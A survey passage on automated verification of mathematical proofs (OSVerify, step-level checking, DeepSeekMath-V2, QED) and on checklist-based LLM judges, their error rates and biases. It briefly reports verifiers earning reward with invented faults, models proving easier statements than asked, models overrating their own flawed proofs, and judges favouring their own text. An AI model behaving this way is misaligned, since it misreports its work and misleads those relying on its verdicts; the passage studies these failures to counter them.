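OSVerify is a verifier for the common case where experts will read every proof that passes. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) note that valid proofs of hard theorems are rare, so rejecting one may lose a discovery. They therefore maximise s, the share of flawed proofs the verifier rejects, while keeping f, the share of valid proofs it rejects, below a cap such as 5%. Both symbols are used as in the earlier discussion of selective revision.

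If p is the share of submitted proofs that are valid, the number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one found is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) / (p(1 − f))

With p at 2% and f at 5%, raising s from 38% to 70% cuts the number from about 33 to about 16.

The simplest way to respect the cap is to ask for many verdicts on each proof and reject it only if enough of them are negative. More votes give a steadier estimate of what the model thinks of the whole proof, but Nie and colleagues found that s soon stopped rising. OSVerify instead divides the job into two stages:

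1. An *error proposer* splits the proof in two, then splits each half again. It examines the whole proof and each part for possible errors, always with the full text in view. Its aim is to miss nothing, so it makes many false complaints.
2. An *error validator* considers one proposed error at a time and labels it as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error, and the share of "substantial" labels becomes the error's score.

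The proof's score is the score of its worst error, since one fatal mistake invalidates it. OSVerify rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold chosen to keep f below the cap.

The design relies on a specific proposed error being easier to judge than a whole proof. When the open model gpt-oss-120b judged entire proofs from the First Proof challenge, it scored the flawed proof as more suspect than the valid one in 68% of pairs. When it judged individual proposed errors, the corresponding figure was 90%.

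The main test used three sets of proofs with known verdicts. Putnam100 has 58 flawed and 50 valid solutions to university competition problems, Hard2Verify has 163 flawed and 37 valid model-written solutions, and FirstProof-Eval has 59 flawed and 35 valid solutions to research problems. Nie and colleagues withheld the reference solutions and Lean from the verifiers, and chose weak models to imitate problems at the edge of a model's ability. The table gives s for gpt-oss-120b with f capped at 5%.

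| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the method rejected too many valid proofs to meet the cap, so the only permissible policy was to accept everything. OSVerify calls the model more times than a vote of 16, but it did better on FirstProof-Eval when both methods had the same token budget.

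The improvement over voting is large and appears on all three sets, but the exact percentages are less certain. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the results. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid proofs, so a 5% cap on false rejections allows just one, which is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 13%. The Putnam100 figures are the least convincing because the valid solutions are official and the flawed ones come from models. A verifier could partly tell them apart by style, as the rule about dashes did. Training the validator helped most on this set, and the training data included other Putnam problems.

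With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other reviews missed. It reported a mistake in each of 11 mathematical preprints by OpenAI, and experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after correction. Liu also describes a revision loop on a manuscript about two bases in representation theory. GPT-6 Pro wrote the first draft and a coding agent reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by other models found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof again. These cases are good evidence that OSVerify catches real mistakes, but they do not show how often it reports mistakes that aren't there.

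### Writing out every step

Another way to make a verifier stricter is to have it supply the detail that the proof omits. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) splits a proof into single deductions and has an agent expand each one. For every step, the agent records which earlier statements the step uses, which outside theorems it needs and what it treats as routine. A step counts as verified only if the expansion is complete and every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source. If the agent finds a definite error, it rechecks whether the error is real or a matter of convention. The agent accepts the proof once all steps are verified, and rejects it if the agent confirms an error or stops making progress.

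Sun tested this on 21 proofs from the First Proof challenge. The agent rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. The three false rejections came from conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one, the experts assumed that a certain group consisted of matrices, but the agent did not, because the general definition does not require it.

A much simpler method, in which the same model read the proof one sentence at a time without the detailed records, also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly on average. It caught 9 of the 10 invalid proofs and passed 9 of the 11 valid ones. The records may have made the model stricter, but a difference of one proof on each side is too small to settle this. Even the perfect score on invalid proofs is compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 26%. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when just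 asked to find flaws or gaps, and suspects that it had been trained on the published problems.

Mahdavi and colleagues tried a cruder version, in which GPT-OSS-120B judged each step separately and a proof passed only if every step did. Precision rose from 74% to 89%, but recall fell from 79% to 36%. The verifier has many chances to raise an unfounded objection in a long proof, and a single one is enough to reject it. OSVerify's validator and Sun's second look at each error are meant to reduce this problem.

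### Training a verifier to report real faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to do this kind of checking. Experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to proofs that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to those with fatal errors. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to list the faults in a proof and score it, and its reward was higher the closer its score came to the expert's.

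Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full marks even if the faults it lists do not exist. An author who tried to fix those faults would be working on the wrong parts of the proof.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check the verifier's reports. It learned from experts' ratings of whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier could no longer earn full marks with invented faults. The average quality of its reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. Some of the rise may be over-optimisation, because the meta-verifier's ratings had also guided the training.

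The same team then trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work to the verifier's standard. Before this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one response tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. For the hardest problems, the trained model starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 best proofs so far, selects several reports from the checks on each, preferring those that list faults, and writes one revision per report. The cycle repeats until a proof passes all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds.

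Requiring 64 passes makes false acceptances much less likely if the checks make different mistakes. If a single check misses a certain flaw 90% of the time, 64 independent checks all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But the requirement can also reject many valid proofs. If each check wrongly rejects a valid proof 1% of the time, the proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time, and at 5% it passes less than 4% of the time. The second check matters because a verifier that reports nonexistent faults would make this rule almost useless. The rule also does little about a flaw that the model always misses. GPT-5's seven false acceptances, which remained after a vote of five, suggest that such flaws exist.

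Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs from this search. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

### Seventeen accepted proofs

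Competition problems have known solutions, so answers to them are fairly quick to mark. QED, the system built by An and colleagues, worked on 18 research projects that experts believed to be unsolved. Its verifier first compares the claim the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, because models sometimes prove an easier statement. It then checks that the proof is complete, that the cited theorems exist as stated and that the parts of the argument fit together. The verifier reads a proof step by step only if the proof passes these checks.

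With GPT-5.5 as the model, the verifier read 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. Experts then reviewed those 17 and accepted every one.

This is an excellent result, but 17 proofs is a small sample. If a share q of the proofs QED accepts were flawed, the chance of 17 valid ones in a row would be (1 − q)^17, which falls to 5% when q is about 16%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 16% of accepted proofs could be flawed in the long run. This calculation assumes that the 17 proofs are independent. They come from at most 18 projects, and some may address the same problem, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

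The 16% limit applies to accepted proofs. A separate limit applies to the share of flawed proofs that the verifier accepts. If all 197 rejected candidates were flawed, the verifier caught 197 out of 197, and the same calculation limits this share to about 1.5%. This limit is much lower because the verifier read far more flawed proofs than it accepted valid ones.

The 17 acceptances also don't show how many of the 197 rejected candidates were valid. Many were probably early drafts with real faults, which the loop later revised. But if 17 of the rejected candidates were valid, the verifier's recall would be only 50%. Rejecting valid proofs would also add to the cost of a run, and QED's successful projects already cost between about $50 and $1,000 each.

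## Writing a checklist for open-ended answers and choosing how the judge applies it

Unlike a proof, a reply to the ibuprofen question from the first section can be good in some ways and poor in others. A checklist sets the standard in advance, whereas a judge told only to rate the reply's quality has to supply its own, which may change with the next reply.

Giving a judge criteria can bring its scores closer to those of human experts. In *iRULER* (2026), a tool for revising essays, two writing tutors scored essays against criteria. Agreement with the tutors' total scores was 0.88 for a model judge given the same criteria and 0.76 for a judge without the criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement.

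### From a vague demand to separate criteria

Some criteria come straight from the request, such as "list three reasons", while others depend on the situation. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, give the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request doesn't mention them. Such unstated expectations make up 39.4% of the criteria in ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for research reports, according to a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*.

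For each request in *RubricBench*, two people separately wrote 2 to 10 yes/no questions, each about a single requirement. They worked from the request alone, because someone who has read the answers may write criteria that favour one of them. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only what both writers agreed on, and removed subjective items. The merged lists were then checked for contradictions and overlaps. Most finished lists had four to six items.

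In specialist fields, experts usually write the criteria. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. This takes a lot of time. The ResearchRubrics benchmark took over 2,800 hours of human work for about 2,600 criteria, and ExpertLongBench took more than ten hours of expert time per task.

A model can write a checklist in a single call. One prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tells the model to identify the task and any stated constraints, sketch what a strong answer would cover, list the likely failures, and then write four to seven criteria that a judge can check independently.

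### What makes a criterion usable

Each criterion should contain one requirement. Suppose a 3-point criterion for the ibuprofen reply is "mentions at least one of stomach ulcers, kidney disease and blood thinners". A reply that mentions only ulcers earns all 3 points. If the criterion required all three, the same reply would earn nothing. With a separate 1-point criterion for each, it would earn 1 point.

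Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured this effect on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with physician-written criteria. They split the combined criteria and had the same model grade the same replies again. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8.4 points with one grader and 15.9 with another, while splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by 18.9. The ranking of six models stayed the same, so combined criteria may do little harm when comparing models. They are a bigger problem for revision, because a reviser who sees only "not met" cannot tell which part is missing. However, splitting an "at least one" criterion changes its meaning if the physician intended any one item to be enough, as is sometimes the case.

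The wording should also leave little to interpretation. "Names at least two warning signs" is easier to apply consistently than "gives suitable warnings". Judges can also differ in how they apply absolute terms. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), human raters gave the top level for factual accuracy, "Entirely accurate", to 50 of 120 answers. One judge gave it to 70 of the 117 answers it rated, while another seldom used it. The study did not test whether different wording would have brought the judges closer to the raters.

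A criterion can also demand more than the task does. Dixit and Hosseini asked five models to check the HealthBench Professional criteria for faults, and a majority of the models judged 55.9% of the criteria too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. But the models agreed poorly about which criteria had faults, so the figure is only a reason to have people review the criteria.

Finally, a checklist's weights should reflect how much each criterion matters. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written checklists gave more weight to the less essential criteria. GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by playing a panel of five experts, so the human experts may have been right in some of these cases.

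### Criteria that a program can check

A program can check a word limit, count numbered points, confirm that a file is valid JSON (a common data format) or search for a required phrase. It returns the same result every time and saves a call to the judge. Programs can also check some criteria about reasoning. LLMEval-Logic, a benchmark in Chen and colleagues' survey, pairs its checklist items with a theorem prover.

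A program that searches for words does not check what the reply says about them. If a criterion requires a warning about black stools, a search for "black stools" passes "black stools are nothing to worry about" and fails a correct warning about "tarry stools". The program can check for an exact phrase the user requested, but the judge has to decide whether the reply gives a warning.

Ease of checking is also a poor reason to include a criterion. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, checklists written by models already tend to focus more on format and length than on whether the task is feasible or safe. If a checklist includes a word limit that the user never requested, the reviser could cut something useful to meet it.

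### Checklists written by models and by people

*RubricBench* tests how much it matters who writes the checklist. In each of its 1,147 pairs of answers, people have chosen the better one, and the judge has to make the same choice. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the judges.

| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
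| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because the benchmark favours difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human checklists than with their own. Generating more checklists did not close the gap, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 48.0% with 4 generated checklists to 46.8% with 32.

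In one benchmark request, the user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human checklist requires the reply to notice this and ask for the rate. The model's checklist covers the calculation, so a reply that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails. A revision loop using the model's checklist would send the better reply back to be rewritten with a number.

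The comparison somewhat favors the human checklists, because their quality control included spot checks of whether they separated good answers from bad ones, and the judges' own checklists had no such check. The pairs are also harder than everyday requests, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. But a poor checklist can be worse than none. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, simple model-written checklists lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on another set of paired answers from 55.6% to 42.9%.

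Models write better checklists when they are given more than the request. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) generates checklists for financial research with guidance from experts. On two of three benchmarks, scores from its checklists were closer to those from expert-written checklists than any other generator's were, and on the third it roughly tied with the best. *RubricRAG* (2026) shows the model human-written checklists for similar questions, which makes the model's own checklists more like human ones. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an automated method agreed with human judgments of long research answers more closely than human-written checklists did.

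These results suggest that models mainly struggle to guess what an expert would care about. A reasonable compromise is to have a model draft the criteria from a reference answer, trusted sources or similar expert checklists. Someone who knows the task can then add missing criteria and delete demands the user never made.

### Turning the verdicts into a score

HealthBench and many later systems combine the verdicts in the same way:

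score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

A negative weight marks something the reply should not do, so "met" then means that the reply did it. The ibuprofen checklist could have these weights:

- 5 for saying that three weeks is too long to go on without medical advice;
- 3 for mentioning conditions and medicines that raise the risk;
- 2 for naming warning signs that call for urgent care;
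- −4 for telling the reader to exceed the maximum dose on bad days.

The positive weights add up to 10. A draft that meets the first and third criteria but gives the dangerous advice scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3. Removing that advice raises the score to 0.7, and adding the missing conditions and medicines raises it to 1.0.

The reviser needs the individual verdicts as well as the score, because a reply that meets only the second criterion also scores 0.3 but needs different changes.

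Adding up weights also lets a reply's good points offset dangerous advice. A reply that meets all three positive criteria and recommends the excessive dose scores 0.6, while a harmless reply that only says to see a doctor scores 0.5. If the dangerous reply should never win, the fourth criterion has to fail a reply outright instead of taking off points.

### Choosing how the judge gives its verdicts

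The same checklist can produce different verdicts depending on how the judge uses it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a standard judge that considered one criterion at a time, wrote a critique and then answered yes or no. They varied each of these three features separately and measured how accurate the verdicts were and how well they worked as training rewards.

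They used two small judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the more capable GPT-OSS-20B, to train two even smaller models on medical and scientific questions. The trained models then took four tests, including HealthBench. Each choice therefore has 16 comparisons of training results, one for each combination of judge, trained model and test. Accuracy has eight settings because the verdicts cover two subjects instead of four tests.

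| Change to the judge | Accuracy of its verdicts | Scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of yes/no | Mostly higher with the smaller judge, lower in all 4 settings with the larger | Higher in 10 of 16 |
| Verdict before critique | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 | Best or tied for best in 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 | Higher in 6 of 16 |

A judge can apply each criterion as a yes/no question or as a rating. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and a group provides no training signal if all eight get the same reward. If one answer names a single warning sign and another explains four, both may pass a yes/no criterion, but a rating can separate them. Ratings produced fewer tied pairs of answers in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings gave better training results in seven of eight comparisons,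 even though they were less accurate than its yes/no verdicts. With the smaller judge, ratings gave better results in only three of eight.

Many of the differences were small. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings raised one model's score from 0.557 to 0.589 on a science test, but only from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench. The printed rating prompt lists the score before the explanation, while the standard yes/no prompt lists the explanation first, so some of the ratings' advantage may come from the order.

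Ratings also changed less than yes/no verdicts when the judge repeated its assessment or received stricter or more lenient instructions. That comparison favours ratings, because it counts a change from 7 to 8 as a small disagreement and a change from yes to no as a complete one. Critiques matched yes/no verdicts better than ratings in seven of eight settings.

**Critique before or after the verdict.** When Qwen2.5-3B was the judge, giving the verdict before the critique was best or tied for best in all eight training comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the order made little difference. Judges that gave the verdict first passed more criteria overall, which meant fewer false rejections but more false acceptances. In seven of eight settings, their critiques also supported their verdicts more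 often, which matters if a reviser will act on the critique. Judges that wrote no critique gave the most repeatable verdicts, but they leave a reviser with only the list of failed criteria to act on.

Judging all criteria in one call takes less compute, but it made Qwen2.5-3B more lenient, especially on criteria early or in the middle of the list. In one scientific setting, the share of answer groups with identical rewards rose from 2.6% to 33.8% for Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 4.3% to 7.6% for GPT-OSS-20B in the corresponding setting. A capable judge can probably handle a short list in one call, while a weak judge should take the criteria one at a time.

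These results support testing a judge in its intended role, since the more accurate format was not always the better one for training. (Training on checklist scores and measuring a judge's error rates both have their own sections later.)

### Using the judge to revise or select answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a judge could improve answers without training. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B answered 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, and GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B judged the answers.

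For revision, the judge read the answer and the checklist and chose one to three general instructions from a list of eight, such as "check factual claims" or "address every part of the request". In a separate call, without the checklist, it turned these into specific feedback on the answer. The answering model then revised once. (A later section compares critics that can see the checklist with critics that cannot.)

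The average score rose by 1.1 to 22.8 points out of 100 in all eight combinations of answering model, judge and subject. The gain depended a good deal on the choice of judge, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's feedback produced the larger gain in every matched comparison.

For *best-of-N* selection, the model wrote 4, 8, 20 or 40 separate answers, and the judge chose the best. The chosen answer beat a single answer in all 32 settings, and the mean gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40. The average quality of the answers hardly changed, so the gain came from the judge's choices.

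Having the judge choose between unfinished answers was less reliable. On scientific questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1 with a single ordinary answer, but 40.5 when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly picked the most promising of four continuations. Judges may find it hard to predict from the opening lines how good an answer will become.

The study's main weakness is that models supplied both the reference labels and the final grades. A majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 determined which verdicts counted as accurate. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the final answers, using the same checklist that the judge had used to guide or select them. If a checklist omits something important, the judge and the grader will both tend to miss it. The results therefore show that another model graded the answers as satisfying the checklists better, but no doctor or scientist confirmed that the answers were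 better.

### How much a model gains from knowing what is missing

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists to separate the ability to find what is wrong with an answer from the ability to fix it. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including essay questions from Korean universities and the California Bar Exam. Each problem has about ten yes/no criteria.

Some criteria came from the institutions that set the questions. For the rest, three models drafted a checklist from the problem and its reference answer, and the researchers corrected it by hand. GPT-4.1 then applied each checklist to the reference answer, and the researchers removed the 1.1% of criteria that the answer failed. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the criteria and considered 96.1% suitable. Their review does not show whether the checklists left out anything important.

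An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, so an answer with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria passes only about 35% of the time. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Each model had up to five turns, including its first answer. In *self-refinement*, the model had to work out for itself what to improve. With targeted feedback, each new prompt listed the criteria that its last answer had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed. Lee and colleagues also tried showing two models the whole checklist without saying which criteria their answers had failed.

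| Model | First answer | Self-refinement | Whole checklist shown | Targeted feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |

Showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist closed about 70% of the gap between self-refinement and targeted feedback. The model could make most of the changes once it knew the criteria, even when it had to find its own failures. When feedback covered only half of the criteria, models fixed their failures on those but still struggled with the rest.

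This is strong evidence that models can act on specific requests, but the scores near 100% overstate how well they solve the problems. Many of the criteria came from a reference answer, so a checklist item may reveal part of the solution. The same checklist and judge also provided both the feedback and the final score. A user who does not know what a good answer contains cannot give feedback this precise.

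Self-refinement did help in some fields. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points overall, and its reasoning became 69.7% shorter after its first answer. It often checked that its earlier answer was consistent instead of trying another approach. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding their own omissions.

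### What a checklist misses

A judge can overlook a fault that its checklist doesn't cover, such as the dangerous dose before the fourth criterion was added. Dixit and Hosseini studied the HealthBench Professional checklists, which physicians wrote. For 89.1% of them, a majority of the five models thought the checklist lacked at least one criterion that the conversation called for. The exact figure is doubtful because the models agreed poorly about faults.

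One partial remedy is to ask the judge, after the listed criteria, whether the reply contains any other serious error. Chen and colleagues describe a related method that counts an answer's errors instead of its good points. Counting errors suits tasks with many acceptable answers, because the likely mistakes can be easier to list than everything a good answer might contain.

A reply can also meet every criterion and still be repetitive, badly ordered or hard to follow. In a legal benchmark cited by Chen and colleagues, checklist scores had a correlation of 0.150 with the true order of quality, where 1 would mean the same order. Asking which of two answers was better gave a correlation of 0.908. Legal writing may be an extreme case, but the difference is large enough to justify also comparing the old and new versions of an answer directly.

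Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, found a similar problem in Korean essays. Three readers used 16 criteria to score 24 essays by models and 6 by students. On a 100-point scale, the models averaged 18.35 points higher than the students. All three readers gave every model essay the maximum score for spelling. The students had the highest or joint highest average for creativity and natural phrasing, the criteria on which the readers agreed least. A total score can therefore favour the qualities that are easiest to assess. The sample is too small to show how students and models compare in general.

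Criteria can also conflict, as in the acronym-writing task in *Self-Refine*. A reply may be unable to include every important warning sign and stay under 80 words. Judges also do not always follow the priorities they are given. In one *RubricBench* case, the checklist required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. *RubricBench* suggests separating mandatory criteria from desirable ones. A program can then reject any answer that fails a mandatory criterion before the judge weighs the rest.

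## Testing a judge model before relying on it

A judge can misapply even a well-written checklist, and a revision loop passes its mistakes to the model as instructions. Error rates depend on the combination of judge, checklist and answers, so a test has to use the same judge, the same checklist and the same kind of answers as the loop will.

### Collecting answers and human labels

The test answers should come from the actual revision loop and include revisions as well as first drafts, because revision tends to remove the obvious faults and leave the subtle ones. Two people who know the subject then mark each criterion as met or failed. They work separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then settle any disagreements.

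The experts' initial disagreements are worth recording, because a judge can't agree with both experts when they disagree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) looked at three benchmarks with several human raters per item. For every criterion, the raters reached only partial or low consensus on more than a third of the items, so the paper measures judges separately on clear and disputed items. Agreement also depends on the type of criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), agreement between judges and people reached 88% of the level between people on a checklist with verifiable criteria, but only 58% and 66% on two subjective ones. If two experts often disagree about a criterion, it probably needs rewriting before any judge can apply it.

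### Measuring the two error rates

The labels show how often the judge falsely rejects met criteria and how often it falsely accepts failed ones. Overall accuracy does not separate these two errors. If 85% of criteria are met, a judge that passes everything is 85% accurate but catches no failures.

A judge's average score can also hide its errors on individual answers. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts on 302 answers. Grok 4.3's scores averaged only 2 points above the experts' because its overly high and overly low scores cancelled out. On a typical answer, its score differed from the experts' by 13 points, the largest gap among the five judges.

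A judge's errors can also cluster in one criterion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, human raters marked 23 answers as failing a criterion about being understandable, including some that contradicted themselves. No judge caught more than 8 of the 23.

With 100 met criteria, a false rejection rate near 10% has a margin of error of about 6 points. With 400, the margin falls to about 3 points. With 100 failed criteria, a catch rate near 80% has a margin of about 8 points. Failed criteria are scarcer, and if 85% of criteria are met, finding 100 failed ones takes about 670 labels, or 67 answers to a ten-item checklist. A judge's errors on the same answer may be related, so it is better to spread the labels over many answers.

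### How many complaints are false

Suppose a judge passes 90% of the criteria that are met and flags 80% of those that are not. If 850 of 1,000 criteria are met, the judge flags 85 of them, along with 120 of the 150 unmet ones, so 85 of its 205 flags, or 41%, are false. If its errors are independent, an answer that meets every item on a ten-item checklist gets at least one false flag 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

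A judge that caught 95% of failed criteria would barely reduce the share of false complaints, which would still be 37%. Halving the false rejection rate to 5% instead would help more, lowering that share to 26%. A faultless answer would then receive a complaint 40% of the time.

The share of false complaints also rises as the answers improve. Once 95% of criteria are met, the original judge makes 95 false complaints for every 40 real ones, so 70% of its complaints are false. The same judge therefore gives worse feedback in later rounds of a successful loop, which is a good reason to stop early or check complaints before acting on them.

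The two rates also distort the overall score. This judge would pass 79.5% of the criteria, not 85%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

true rate = (reported rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of met criteria that the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of failed criteria that it marks as failed. In the example, (0.795 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) recovers the true rate of 0.85. This judge understates the true rate when that rate is above 67% and overstates it when the rate is below 67%. It also understates every improvement, measuring a real gain of 10 points as 7.

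The estimates of q₀ and q₁ add uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the 95% confidence interval to 10 points took about 200 human labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. They suggest first labelling about 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers, then using the results to decide how many more of each to collect.

The correction works only if the rates hold for the answers being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that two models have the same rates, and the rates may also differ between drafts and revisions. The correction applies only to averages, so a reviser still cannot tell which complaints are false.

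### Repeating, swapping, rewording and planting errors

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong. Small changes to the request help show why.

| Test | What it reveals | Rough sample |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same request twice | Verdicts that change by chance | 200 answers measure a 5% rate to within 3 points |
| Swap two answers under comparison | Preference for a position | 200 pairs measure a 12% rate to within 4.5 points |
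| Reword the instructions, keeping their meaning | Dependence on the prompt | 200 answers for each wording |
| Plant a known error in a good answer | Kinds of fault the judge misses | 60 of each kind; if it catches all 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% |

Repeating a request unchanged provides a baseline for the other tests. If 12% of verdicts change after the answers swap order, but 4% change when the same request is repeated, the order accounts for about 8 percentage points. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) points out that consistency alone cannot distinguish a biased verdict from one that was wrong anyway, so the paper measures bias only on verdicts that were right before the change.

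*SoK* (2026), a study of marking legal exams, proposes that a judge and its checklist pass a test on answers with known outcomes before marking real ones. Test answers could include planted errors, such as an ibuprofen reply with the warning about black stools deleted or the maximum dose doubled. Planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones, so a judge that misses them is unsuitable, but one that catches them may still miss subtler faults.

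### Position, length and style

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave 15 judges pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then changed something that should not affect their choice. Seven judges were ordinary language models. The other eight were *decision models*, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost far less.

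Recent language models show almost no position bias as judges. For the five judges from 2026, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than expected by chance, compared with 37 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. All eight decision models, however, had a clear position bias.

Older open models are much worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, and 55.4% of their verdicts reversed when the order of the answers was swapped. Choosing at random would reverse only half, so the order must have driven many of these verdicts. Asking in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie removes the bias, but it doubles the number of judge calls and discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

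Judge models' preference for longer answers has partly reversed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reported a padding bias of 55% for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for the MiniMax models. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five of the 2026 language models punished it, even when the better answer was the padded one. If a test pads only the worse answer, this bias against padding will look like good judgment, so the test has to pad each answer in turn.

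Style can still sway judge models. When the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and tone affected the 2026 language models too. Adding an invented citation to the better answer lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 41%. Some of these drops may be reasonable, because the rewriting could have made answers less clear and some of the citations were implausible. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the decision model Jev also lost 8.8 points of accuracy when the worse answer was written more elaborately. A revision that only polishes a faulty answer could therefore be judged better than the original.

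### Preference for related models' text

Judges tend to favour their own text and that of models from the same family, even when the criteria are objective. For *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether programs passed particular tests, then checked the judgments by running the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program as when an unrelated model had. This ratio compares two small error rates, because GPT-5 judged about 97% of all the tests correctly. For most of the other judges, the ratio was between 1 and 2.

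On HealthBench's medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 too high, relative to its scores for other models. The Llama judges showed no such bias. GPT-5's bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that describe something an answer should not do.

Measuring this preference requires separating it from answer quality, since a judge from a strong family may favour that family's answers because they are better. In a naive comparison, Awuni and colleagues found that the Qwen judge seemed to favour its own family by 16 points, while the Yi judge seemed to have no preference. When they compared how different judges treated the same answers, both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Familiarity may explain much of this effect, as text from their own family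 was easier for the judges to predict, and allowing for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.
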